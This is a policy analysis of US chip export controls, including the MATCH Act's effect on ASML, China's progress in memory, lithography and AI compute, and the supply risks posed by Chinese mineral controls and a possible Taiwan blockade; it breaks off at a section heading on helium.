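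A second set of restrictions in the bill would bar suppliers from sending particular companies any product that US law can cover. These companies include SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Existing rules often depend on what a particular factory makes, so lawmakers fear that a company could buy tools for an old plant and later move them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. The bill would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign components.

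The ban on servicing may matter most in the short run. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a ban on new sales would come late for them. But lithography machines need constant upkeep, and the bill defines servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice.

Allies would have 150 days from enactment to adopt equivalent rules. The Commerce and State departments would then have to certify either that an ally had done so or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm US security. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to the ally's exports. It could later lift those controls if the ally adopted its own.

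If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the first deadline would be 30 May 2027 and the extended one 28 August.

The bill would also widen the legal basis for US control. Its definition covers any foreign product with "more than zero percent" US content, as well as products containing chips that are "presumptively" designed or made with US technology. Few modern chipmaking machines would fall outside the definition, since nearly all contain chips and most chip designers use American software.

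Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* emphasises that the controls would be written into law. This could make them harder to bargain away in a trade deal than the 2025 restriction on design software was. The bill lets the Commerce Department lift controls on an ally's products once that ally adopts its own controls, but has no such provision for American-made equipment.

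### The bill's path through Congress

A House committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. In July, lawmakers moved to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. China denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Support for the bill grew in the autumn because of allegations about smuggled Nvidia chips, although those chips have little to do with ASML's machines. In early December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it to the defence bill. By 9 December, the House's final version of the defence bill included it and two bills on AI chips, and Congress was on track to pass all three within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen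 Huang hearing* (2026).

The measure could still be dropped. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has called the bill too broad and said that it might be delayed until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The April text was broad in at least one respect, since it covered the factories of any company that had a joint venture or technology agreement with one of the restricted Chinese firms. In 2025, Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a similar chip export measure removed from that year's defence bill.

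### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding what ASML can export. On 18 November, its foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November, the lower house of parliament asked Congress not to pass the Match Act in its current form (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). Four days later, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

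In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the MATCH Act was unnecessary because of existing rules and agreements. Dutch members of parliament also warned Congress that the bill risked undermining the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill. The Dutch government would prefer to judge exports case by case.

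China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+. That would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually cited as ASML's service revenue in China, so his estimate probably includes lost machine sales. The research firm Morningstar put €5 billion to €7 billion of Chinese sales at risk but thought ASML could redirect most of that demand elsewhere.

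Morningstar's view is plausible because ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. A machine it could no longer sell to CXMT could go to Samsung or Micron. The immediate loss to ASML might be modest, and memory makers outside China might expand a little sooner. ASML would find it harder to replace lost servicing work, since the machines already in China would stay there.

The sponsors answer that a shared interest in security outweighs these losses. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors argue that American toolmakers now face stricter limits than their foreign competitors. Senator Andy Kim says the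 bill would strengthen diplomacy. The bill does put diplomacy first, but the Dutch government would be negotiating under a deadline, and the law would already specify what happens if it refused.

The Dutch have a better argument about consistency, since Washington lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China while asking ASML to give up sales of older machines. The two companion bills would remove some of this inconsistency, and one of them would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

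### Does Washington have a veto?

Supporters of the MATCH Act often argue that American technology in foreign tools gives Washington the right to control them. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says it would extend US jurisdiction over all allied tools "built with American technology". The practical argument is that foreign companies have to obey because they can't operate without US parts and software.

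There is good evidence that US law reaches foreign suppliers in the chip industry. TSMC gave up one of its largest customers within four months of the first Huawei rule, and Korean memory makers followed the HBM rule although no Korean law required it. Siemens, a German company, complied with the 2025 order on design software. All of these companies would have risked far more by refusing than they lost by complying.

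The veto is less well tested for lithography machines. The Bureau has claimed direct authority over only a narrow set of ASML's products, and it deferred to the Netherlands as soon as the Dutch adopted their own rule. This restraint seems to have been a political choice. The MATCH Act acknowledges that the Commerce Department already has broad powers, and the Bureau could probably have written much of the bill's content as ordinary regulation. Congress wants to change how readily the department uses those powers against an ally.

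The United States could restrict ASML's sales to China without threatening its whole business, by continuing to supply the light sources made in San Diego on condition that no machine containing one went to China. The bill provides for this by letting the Commerce Department restrict how essential components are used. Such a condition is more believable than a general cut-off because it would leave Intel, Micron and TSMC's American factories unaffected.

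European law offers ASML little protection from US chip controls. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws, but it was written to counter US sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran and doesn't cover chip controls. Extending it to cover them would force ASML to break either European or American law.

In April 2026, China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws applied outside their own territory. IO+ reports that decrees adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to follow foreign sanctions. A company that stopped servicing chipmaking machines in China could face such penalties, and Beijing might also restrict exports of raw materials. Washington can probably stop foreign companies from selling to China, but other countries and companies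 would bear much of the cost and may be less willing to cooperate next time.

### Do the controls drive out American content?

Critics argue that each new use of these rules gives foreign companies a reason to stop buying American products, as happened in the satellite industry. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, a European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, began selling satellites advertised as free of controlled US parts. Chinese rockets launched some of them, which the US rules would have prevented. But the company later found that some parts from US suppliers were controlled, and it gave up the product line. The case shows that foreign firms will try to design out American parts, but that this is difficult even for a satellite, which has far fewer suppliers than a chip factory.

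The strength of the incentive to remove US parts depends on the rule. Under a 25% threshold, a toolmaker whose machine has 27% controlled US content can escape the rule by replacing a few parts. Under a zero threshold, it would have to replace all the controlled US parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, it would also have to consider the machines and software used to make its components. The newer rules therefore give allied companies less reason to make small changes, but more reason to look for a complete alternative if one ever becomes practical.

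There is little public evidence so far that toolmakers in allied countries are trying to replace the American parts in their machines. ASML could replace some in its DUV machines, since Gigaphoton of Japan makes lasers that compete with those from San Diego. But the electronics in Gigaphoton's lasers would probably still fall under the MATCH Act's presumption about chips, and ASML has no source of EUV light other than San Diego.

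Chinese customers are different because they lose access. Synopsys has already reported a shift to Chinese design software, and Dassen predicts the same for lithography, arguing that limits on ASML's sales would make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a ban would give China's toolmakers a captive market among chipmakers that would otherwise buy from ASML.

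Moolenaar also predicts that Chinese toolmakers will eventually compete with ASML, but draws the opposite conclusion. The two sides disagree about whether continued sales delay that competition, by taking customers from Chinese toolmakers, or hasten it, by giving China's engineers machines to use and copy. The bans of 2019 and 2022 already gave China a strong reason to replace foreign tools, so another ban would probably add less motivation. A ban on parts and servicing would also make foreign tools harder to replace, because Chinese toolmakers still depend on foreign components.

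## How has China fared without these inputs?

China still makes AI chips, but in 2026 its designers will produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia alone, mainly because they can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Even so, the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only months.

China has lost access to more of these inputs than any other country, so it offers the best available evidence of how a country fares without them. That evidence is imperfect because Chinese companies stocked up before new rules took effect, bought restricted goods through intermediaries, and could still buy some American chips legally. Beijing has also turned some of those chips away. It opened a security investigation into Nvidia's H20 that amounted to an import ban, and it kept out the H200 after Washington allowed its export, as the South China Morning Post reported in May 2026. China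 lost its supplies in stages and with warning, so a sudden loss would probably do more damage.

### Memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the US ban took effect, according to Epoch AI. Samsung shipped more than half of that amount in December alone, for about $1.4 billion.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used it to make about 300,000 Ascend 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the larger 910C, with eight. If one package in five failed, that took:

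(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that HBM smuggled in during 2025 was enough for 150,000 more, and expects Huawei to use up the whole reserve in 2026. The smuggling estimate is speculative because it is based on unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung products.

China's own HBM has arrived late. CXMT, its largest memory maker, had begun producing HBM3E in small quantities by August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Reuters' sources in Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*, said only 20–30% of its chips were usable in October, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT therefore has to start making 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each one it can sell. In tests, its HBM3E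 performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of the year, because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory. HBM from unofficial channels can cost them several times the normal price, and in September Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50%.

Huawei sells its newest chips with own-brand HBM but hasn't said who manufactures it, as Downing (2026) notes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. In late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, will supply enough HBM for 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. That estimate looks high given CXMT's low yield and late start.

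Huawei has also designed around the shortage. Its Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of its planned 2026 output, probably uses memory similar to the LPDDR in phones, which CXMT can make in quantity. The chip has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, so Huawei sells it for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, a version that is better at decode.

### Lithography

SMIC makes China's most advanced chips with immersion DUV machines from ASML, using multi-patterning for the finest layers. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise that density by only about 20%. SMIC has also tried to make 5-nanometre chips but had not reached a viable yield by June 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV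 photolithography progress*.

Estimates of China's output differ widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report of fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis had put SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Factories may run below capacity, but that would not easily explain such a large gap. Hua Hong, a second Chinese foundry, expected to make several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

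Even the lowest estimate is enough for Huawei's AI chips. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the 910C's two dies measured about 665. Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure, the yield formula for logic dies gives 14% for the old size and 30% for the new one. A wafer holds about 140 of the smaller dies, of which 42 would then work. If all 1.5 million of the AI chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 used two of them, it would need:

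3,000,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 71,000 wafers a year, or about 6,000 a month

SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but this leaves plenty of room for them.

Expanding beyond this level is harder because China has little lithography equipment of its own. Chinese suppliers provided 35% of the equipment China's chip factories bought in 2025 but only 18% of the lithography equipment, which was mostly for older chips and packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first machines are for testing at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The machines can reportedly make 28-nanometre chips in a single exposure and 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning, but nobody has published their speed or accuracy. They contain many Japanese parts,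 so the Japanese government could hold up production.

### The EUV prototype

TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that researchers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generates light but "has not yet produced working chips". The team used parts from older ASML machines and hired former ASML engineers. The mirrors are a particular problem because Chinese suppliers can't yet make them as smooth as Zeiss does, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

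China's EUV light sources are also too weak for factory use. In October 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source and claimed that 90% of its parts were Chinese (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts with a different method, while the sources in ASML's production machines reach about 600. Langdao Silex expects mass production in three to five years. South Korean experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. They suspect that such announcements are meant to attract funding and persuade the US government that its restrictions are pointless.

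AI Futures Project bases its forecast on ASML's history. It compares the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC first produced 5-nanometre chips with EUV. If China took as long from 2025, it would reach that stage between 2037 and 2039. A similar calculation gives 2033 to 2036 for Chinese immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips in volume.

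ASML's history alone is weak evidence for forecasting China's progress. China already knows which design worked, and its engineers can take apart ASML's older machines and may get more help from AI than ASML's engineers did. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and Trumpf, which already led their fields, and China has no equivalent suppliers. Dylan Patel expects fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV forecast is closer to the others than it looks, because ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

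### Design software

Huawei's chips are the best evidence that a company can design processors without new American design software. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, ending its normal access to these tools, but Huawei has since designed several generations of AI and phone processors. In 2023 it announced that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for 14-nanometre and older processes. It is unclear how far its 7-nanometre designs still depend on old copies of American programs.

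Empyrean, the best-known Chinese supplier, is strongest in software for analogue circuits and display panels, and other Chinese firms sell tools for particular steps, such as simulation. They are weakest in large digital chips, where no Chinese company has shown that it can replace the whole American set of tools for synthesis, placement and routing, and final timing checks on a leading process. In March 2026, Empyrean's head and other industry leaders called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and urged national consolidation, Tom's Hardware reports. A state fund of $47.5 billion is now shifting its money towards lithography and design software.

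These gaps have mattered less than the shortage of memory. Chinese toolmakers can get design kits from SMIC, so they don't need TSMC's cooperation. The 2022 US control on software for designing gate-all-around transistors has also had little effect so far, because SMIC doesn't mass-produce chips with them. Design software could become a bigger problem when Huawei starts stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, because engineers will need programs that can divide one circuit between two layers and check the timing and heat of both together.

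### How much computing power can China make?

Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's arithmetic rate with that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei's Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. Epoch AI estimates the following output for 2026. The split of computing power between Huawei's chips is approximate and based on their arithmetic rates.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
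|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **All Huawei** | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| **All Nvidia** | | 5.9 million | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, so all Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's total. That would be a smaller share of the American total, which also includes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

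Other estimates are similar or lower. The Institute for Progress, cited by David Feith in a piece for the Hudson Institute, expects Huawei to make 1–2% as much computing power as the United States in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips that year, more than Epoch AI expects, and still put its output at 4% of Nvidia's.

Memory is the main limit, and the table understates it, because foreign HBM supports more than 40% of Huawei's computing power. To see what China could do without it, Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It divides the gap into the amount of usable HBM and the computing power that each company gets from a gigabyte:

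2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times as much computing power for Nvidia

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times as much

CXMT is expected to raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, which shrinks the memory gap. But Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, partly because SMIC has no EUV machines, so lithography starts to replace memory as the main limit. If CXMT's yield stays low, this shift will come later and Huawei will fall further short.

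Huawei does somewhat better on total memory bandwidth, with 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, again using only Chinese HBM. Bandwidth is a better guide to decode performance than arithmetic throughput is. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a buyer gets as much bandwidth per dollar as from a $40,000 Nvidia B300. Huawei's chips can therefore be good value for running models, though there aren't enough of them.

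### Foreign chips and rented computers

Chinese companies have far more computing power than their own industry has supplied. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that they could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of Epoch AI's figure for the world total.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
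| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Computers rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Only about a third of China's AI computing power comes from Chinese-designed chips, and many of those contain foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. Huawei used TSMC dies in its 910C chip, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

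The estimates for smuggling and renting are weak. When news broke of an alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised its median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk also worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models seem to need and again arrived at a total of 2.8 million, but this agreement is weak support because it depends on an assumption about usage. The method found that the models needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that this was 20% of companies' total capacity. If it were 40%, the total would be 1.4 million.

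Chinese companies can legally rent computing power abroad in many cases, because US controls have focused on where chips go rather than who uses them. For example, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's computing power. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate that renting adds 56% to the computing power of the chips inside China. Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access could reduce this renting.

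Licensed sales could have the opposite effect. A US rule of January 2026 limits H200 exports to China to half of the chip's total US sales, which could allow up to a million units, according to Epoch AI. In November, a House committee said the US government had cleared nearly 900,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers over six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by CFR. If these were all H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, they would match the computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026. But a licence doesn't guarantee delivery, especially when Beijing discourages imports.

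### Why are Chinese models so close?

Training one excellent model takes only a small part of the computing power that China can use. The earlier example, a 90-day run on 72,000 Rubin GPUs, would require about 290,000 H100s to finish in the same time, a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate of that computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* therefore argues that the total matters less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one leading developer. Those chips are now spread over many companies and sites. ChinaTalk's demand estimate includes only about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training, which would take nearly seven months to complete the same run.

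Much of China's AI training still happens on Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete the run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Part of the problem is that Nvidia's software has had many more years of use and correction. Huawei is trying to compensate for its weaker chips by connecting up to 8,192 of them in one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. It hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well distant chips in such a system communicate.

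Computers rented abroad probably help with training too. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and other countries. But the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, so the data centre's distance from China matters little. Rules on taking Chinese data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

Efficient training also explains part of how Chinese developers have managed with fewer chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or less than two months on some 2,000 chips. This figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the run was still small by American standards. Efficiency does less to explain why Chinese developers stay close to the frontier, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and American companies can use them with far more chips.

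Chinese developers can also train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. Distillation needs little computing power. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each total 20 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation would explain a gap of months particularly well, since a developer can copy a model only after someone else has released it. But it doesn't replace pre-training, and the American companies that complain about it have a commercial interest in complaining.

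Nobody has separated these effects. Access to Nvidia chips, in China or abroad, seems the most important, because the other methods still need a large and reliable cluster. Test scores also don't measure how a chip shortage affects a business. A company with few chips can release a very good model and still be unable to serve many customers or run many experiments. *A big lesson of my China visit*, published in Understanding AI and written after visits to several leading developers, concluded that compute shortages were holding back Chinese AI.

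### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls can point to a fairly direct effect on Huawei's chip output. Huawei bought HBM in bulk until the ban, and it is now short of memory even though SMIC has enough logic capacity to make more AI chips. Without the ban, Huawei could probably have ordered HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix and made many more chips. Smuggling can't easily fill the gap. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its expected domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. On this view, the narrow gap in models is a poor measure of success, because the controls matter more for running millions of AI agents, serving customers and testing research ideas.

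Critics point to how quickly China is replacing foreign suppliers. Chinese toolmakers' share of the country's equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, and one of them, Naura, has overtaken KLA in sales. New factory capacity must now use at least 50% domestic equipment. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese developers are also adapting their models to Chinese chips. In April 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would move to Huawei's chips, a few days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called such a move "a horrible outcome" for the United States. Customers like DeepSeek find faults and help Huawei fix its software, which is how Nvidia's software became so good.

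Some of this would have happened anyway, since Beijing had set self-sufficiency as a goal by 2015. Lithography also fits the critics' argument poorly. The ban on EUV machines is among the oldest restrictions, yet Chinese suppliers have made the least progress in lithography. Strong motivation evidently isn't enough when the technology is this difficult. The critics have a better case in etching and deposition, where Chinese suppliers were already closer to their rivals and mainly needed customers. AI Futures Project observes that Chinese factories avoid domestic lithography machines whenever they can get ASML's, so further restrictions could lead more factories to use the domestic ones.

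The two views lead to different expectations for the next few years:

| | If controls mainly hold China back | If they mainly speed up self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | CXMT's HBM yield stays low; domestic immersion machines remain in testing | CXMT makes HBM3E in volume; about 20 domestic immersion machines enter factories |
| 2028 | Huawei makes about 1% of Nvidia's computing power with Chinese memory | Huawei makes several times that share |
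| 2030 | EUV machines still make no commercial chips | EUV machines make working chips, and Huawei sells stacked AI chips |
| Models | The gap with the US grows as foreign chips wear out | The gap stays at months, with models trained on Chinese chips |

Both views could be partly right. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China's HBM wafer production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from less than 1 million in 2026. Even that would be only half to four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

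## What could interrupt the supply the United States relies on?

A blockade of Taiwan would do the most damage, because it would halt nearly all production of frontier AI chips. Smaller interruptions are more likely, and several have already happened. Since late 2024, China has restricted exports of minerals, the war with Iran has cut off about 30% of the world's helium supply, and a dispute with a small toolmaker has threatened the largest supplier of HBM. Chipmakers coped each time, partly because they had stocks, other suppliers or time to negotiate.

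### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how governments turn economic dependence into power. It describes how many global networks grow unevenly, so that a few central nodes have far more connections than the rest. A government with authority over such a node can deny an adversary access to the network (the chokepoint effect) or collect information from what passes through the node (the panopticon effect).

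One of their two cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union, under American pressure, ordered it to.

According to Farrell and Newman, a government needs both authority over the node and domestic institutions and norms that let it use that authority. In their other case, the internet, American agencies gathered a great deal of intelligence from US companies, but the United States lacked comparable legal machinery for cutting other countries off. For chips, it has the Bureau of Industry and Security. China has dominated the refining of many minerals for decades but passed a general export control law only in 2020.

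Critics reply that countries adapt when a supplier cuts them off, and that mutual dependence discourages suppliers from doing so. Both happened to some extent after China interrupted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. The interruption lasted about two months, and Japan then paid for new supplies from Australia. But a decade later Japan still bought more than half its rare earths from China, so adaptation can be slow even for a rich country with a clear warning.

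### China's mineral controls

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and makes close to 90% of the permanent magnets that contain them, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*. Chip factories need only small amounts of rare earths. Yttrium oxide protects the inside of etching machines from plasma, and rare earth magnets help move the wafer stages in lithography machines. Gallium and germanium, which are not rare earths, are used mainly in the lasers, optical fibres and power converters around AI chips.

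China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a move widely seen as retaliation for new US chip restrictions, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 it also required export licences for seven rare earths.

In October 2025, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese material. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled materials made up at least 0.1% of a product's value. China also planned to review applications involving advanced chips case by case. These rules resembled the US *de minimis* and foreign direct product rules. China suspended its rules after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that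 month.

| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign products | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

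("Dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses.) The suspensions first ran for a year, but in November 2026 Beijing extended them by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that Beijing gave no reason for the short extension of the rare earth suspension. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted that the new dates roughly match the end of the US–China trade truce. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports that Washington proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods in late November and that China reserved the right to take "necessary measures" in response.

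The losses depend heavily on the mineral. In 2024, the US Geological Survey estimated that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the US economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of GDP. A shortage of rare-earth magnets caused more visible trouble in May 2025, when it forced Ford to close a Chicago car factory for a week.

The controls have been most useful to Beijing in negotiations. The June 2025 deal that ended the US restriction on design software also committed China to approve export applications for controlled goods. In May 2026, the White House listed a Chinese promise to address mineral shortages among the results of Trump's visit to Beijing. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* argues that Beijing also uses information from the licensing system to map its adversaries' defence industries, a form of the panopticon effect.

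China has also tried to make adaptation harder. In June 2026, it restricted exports to ten US entities, including the rare earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the step as largely symbolic for magnet exports but forecasts higher costs and delays for American rare earth projects. Most Western alternatives will not reach full scale before about 2035 in any case.

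### A blockade or war over Taiwan

A blockade could stop TSMC's factories without damaging them. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and has less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which fuels nearly half its electricity. The factories also need Japanese photoresist and a steady supply of spare parts. A long power cut would ruin many of the wafers in production, so output would take months to recover even after the power returned.

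Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares such a crisis with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Countries hold large reserves of oil and can buy it from many producers, but companies can't stockpile chips as easily. Switching to a different chip can also mean changing their software and getting products certified again.

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated in February that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global GDP. Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, South Korea's by 23%, China's by 11% and the United States' by 6.6%, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. The American loss would be about $2 trillion, about 600 times the estimated loss from a gallium and germanium ban.

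Estimates of the economic loss from a blockade vary more. Chatham House cites a Bloomberg forecast that global GDP would fall by 5%. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates a fall of 2.8%, or $2.7 trillion.

Such estimates depend on how easily companies could replace Taiwanese chips. An earlier version of the Bloomberg model, described in Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, assumed that production of advanced electronics would fall by 60% in a blockade and 85% in a war, when much of South Korea's output would also be lost. It also assumed that manufacturers would cut production in line with their chip supply. These assumptions may be too pessimistic for products that could use older chips, but they are too optimistic for frontier AI chips because every Rubin logic die comes from Taiwan.

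China has a strong economic reason not to attack Taiwan. Nearly $1.3 trillion of its trade, including a third of its imports, passes through the Taiwan Strait, according to a CSIS study summarised in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). But China could block Taiwan's ports while keeping its own ships moving, at least until insurers withdrew or other countries imposed sanctions. US export controls have also weakened the deterrent a little, because Chinese AI companies can no longer order their best chips from TSMC and would lose less if TSMC stopped production.

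In February, Bloomberg Economics did not think war was imminent. But even a 1% annual chance, to use an illustrative figure, of losing $10.6 trillion amounts to an average loss of $106 billion a year. This is why governments might spend heavily to protect against a war that will probably not happen.

### Helium since the Iran war

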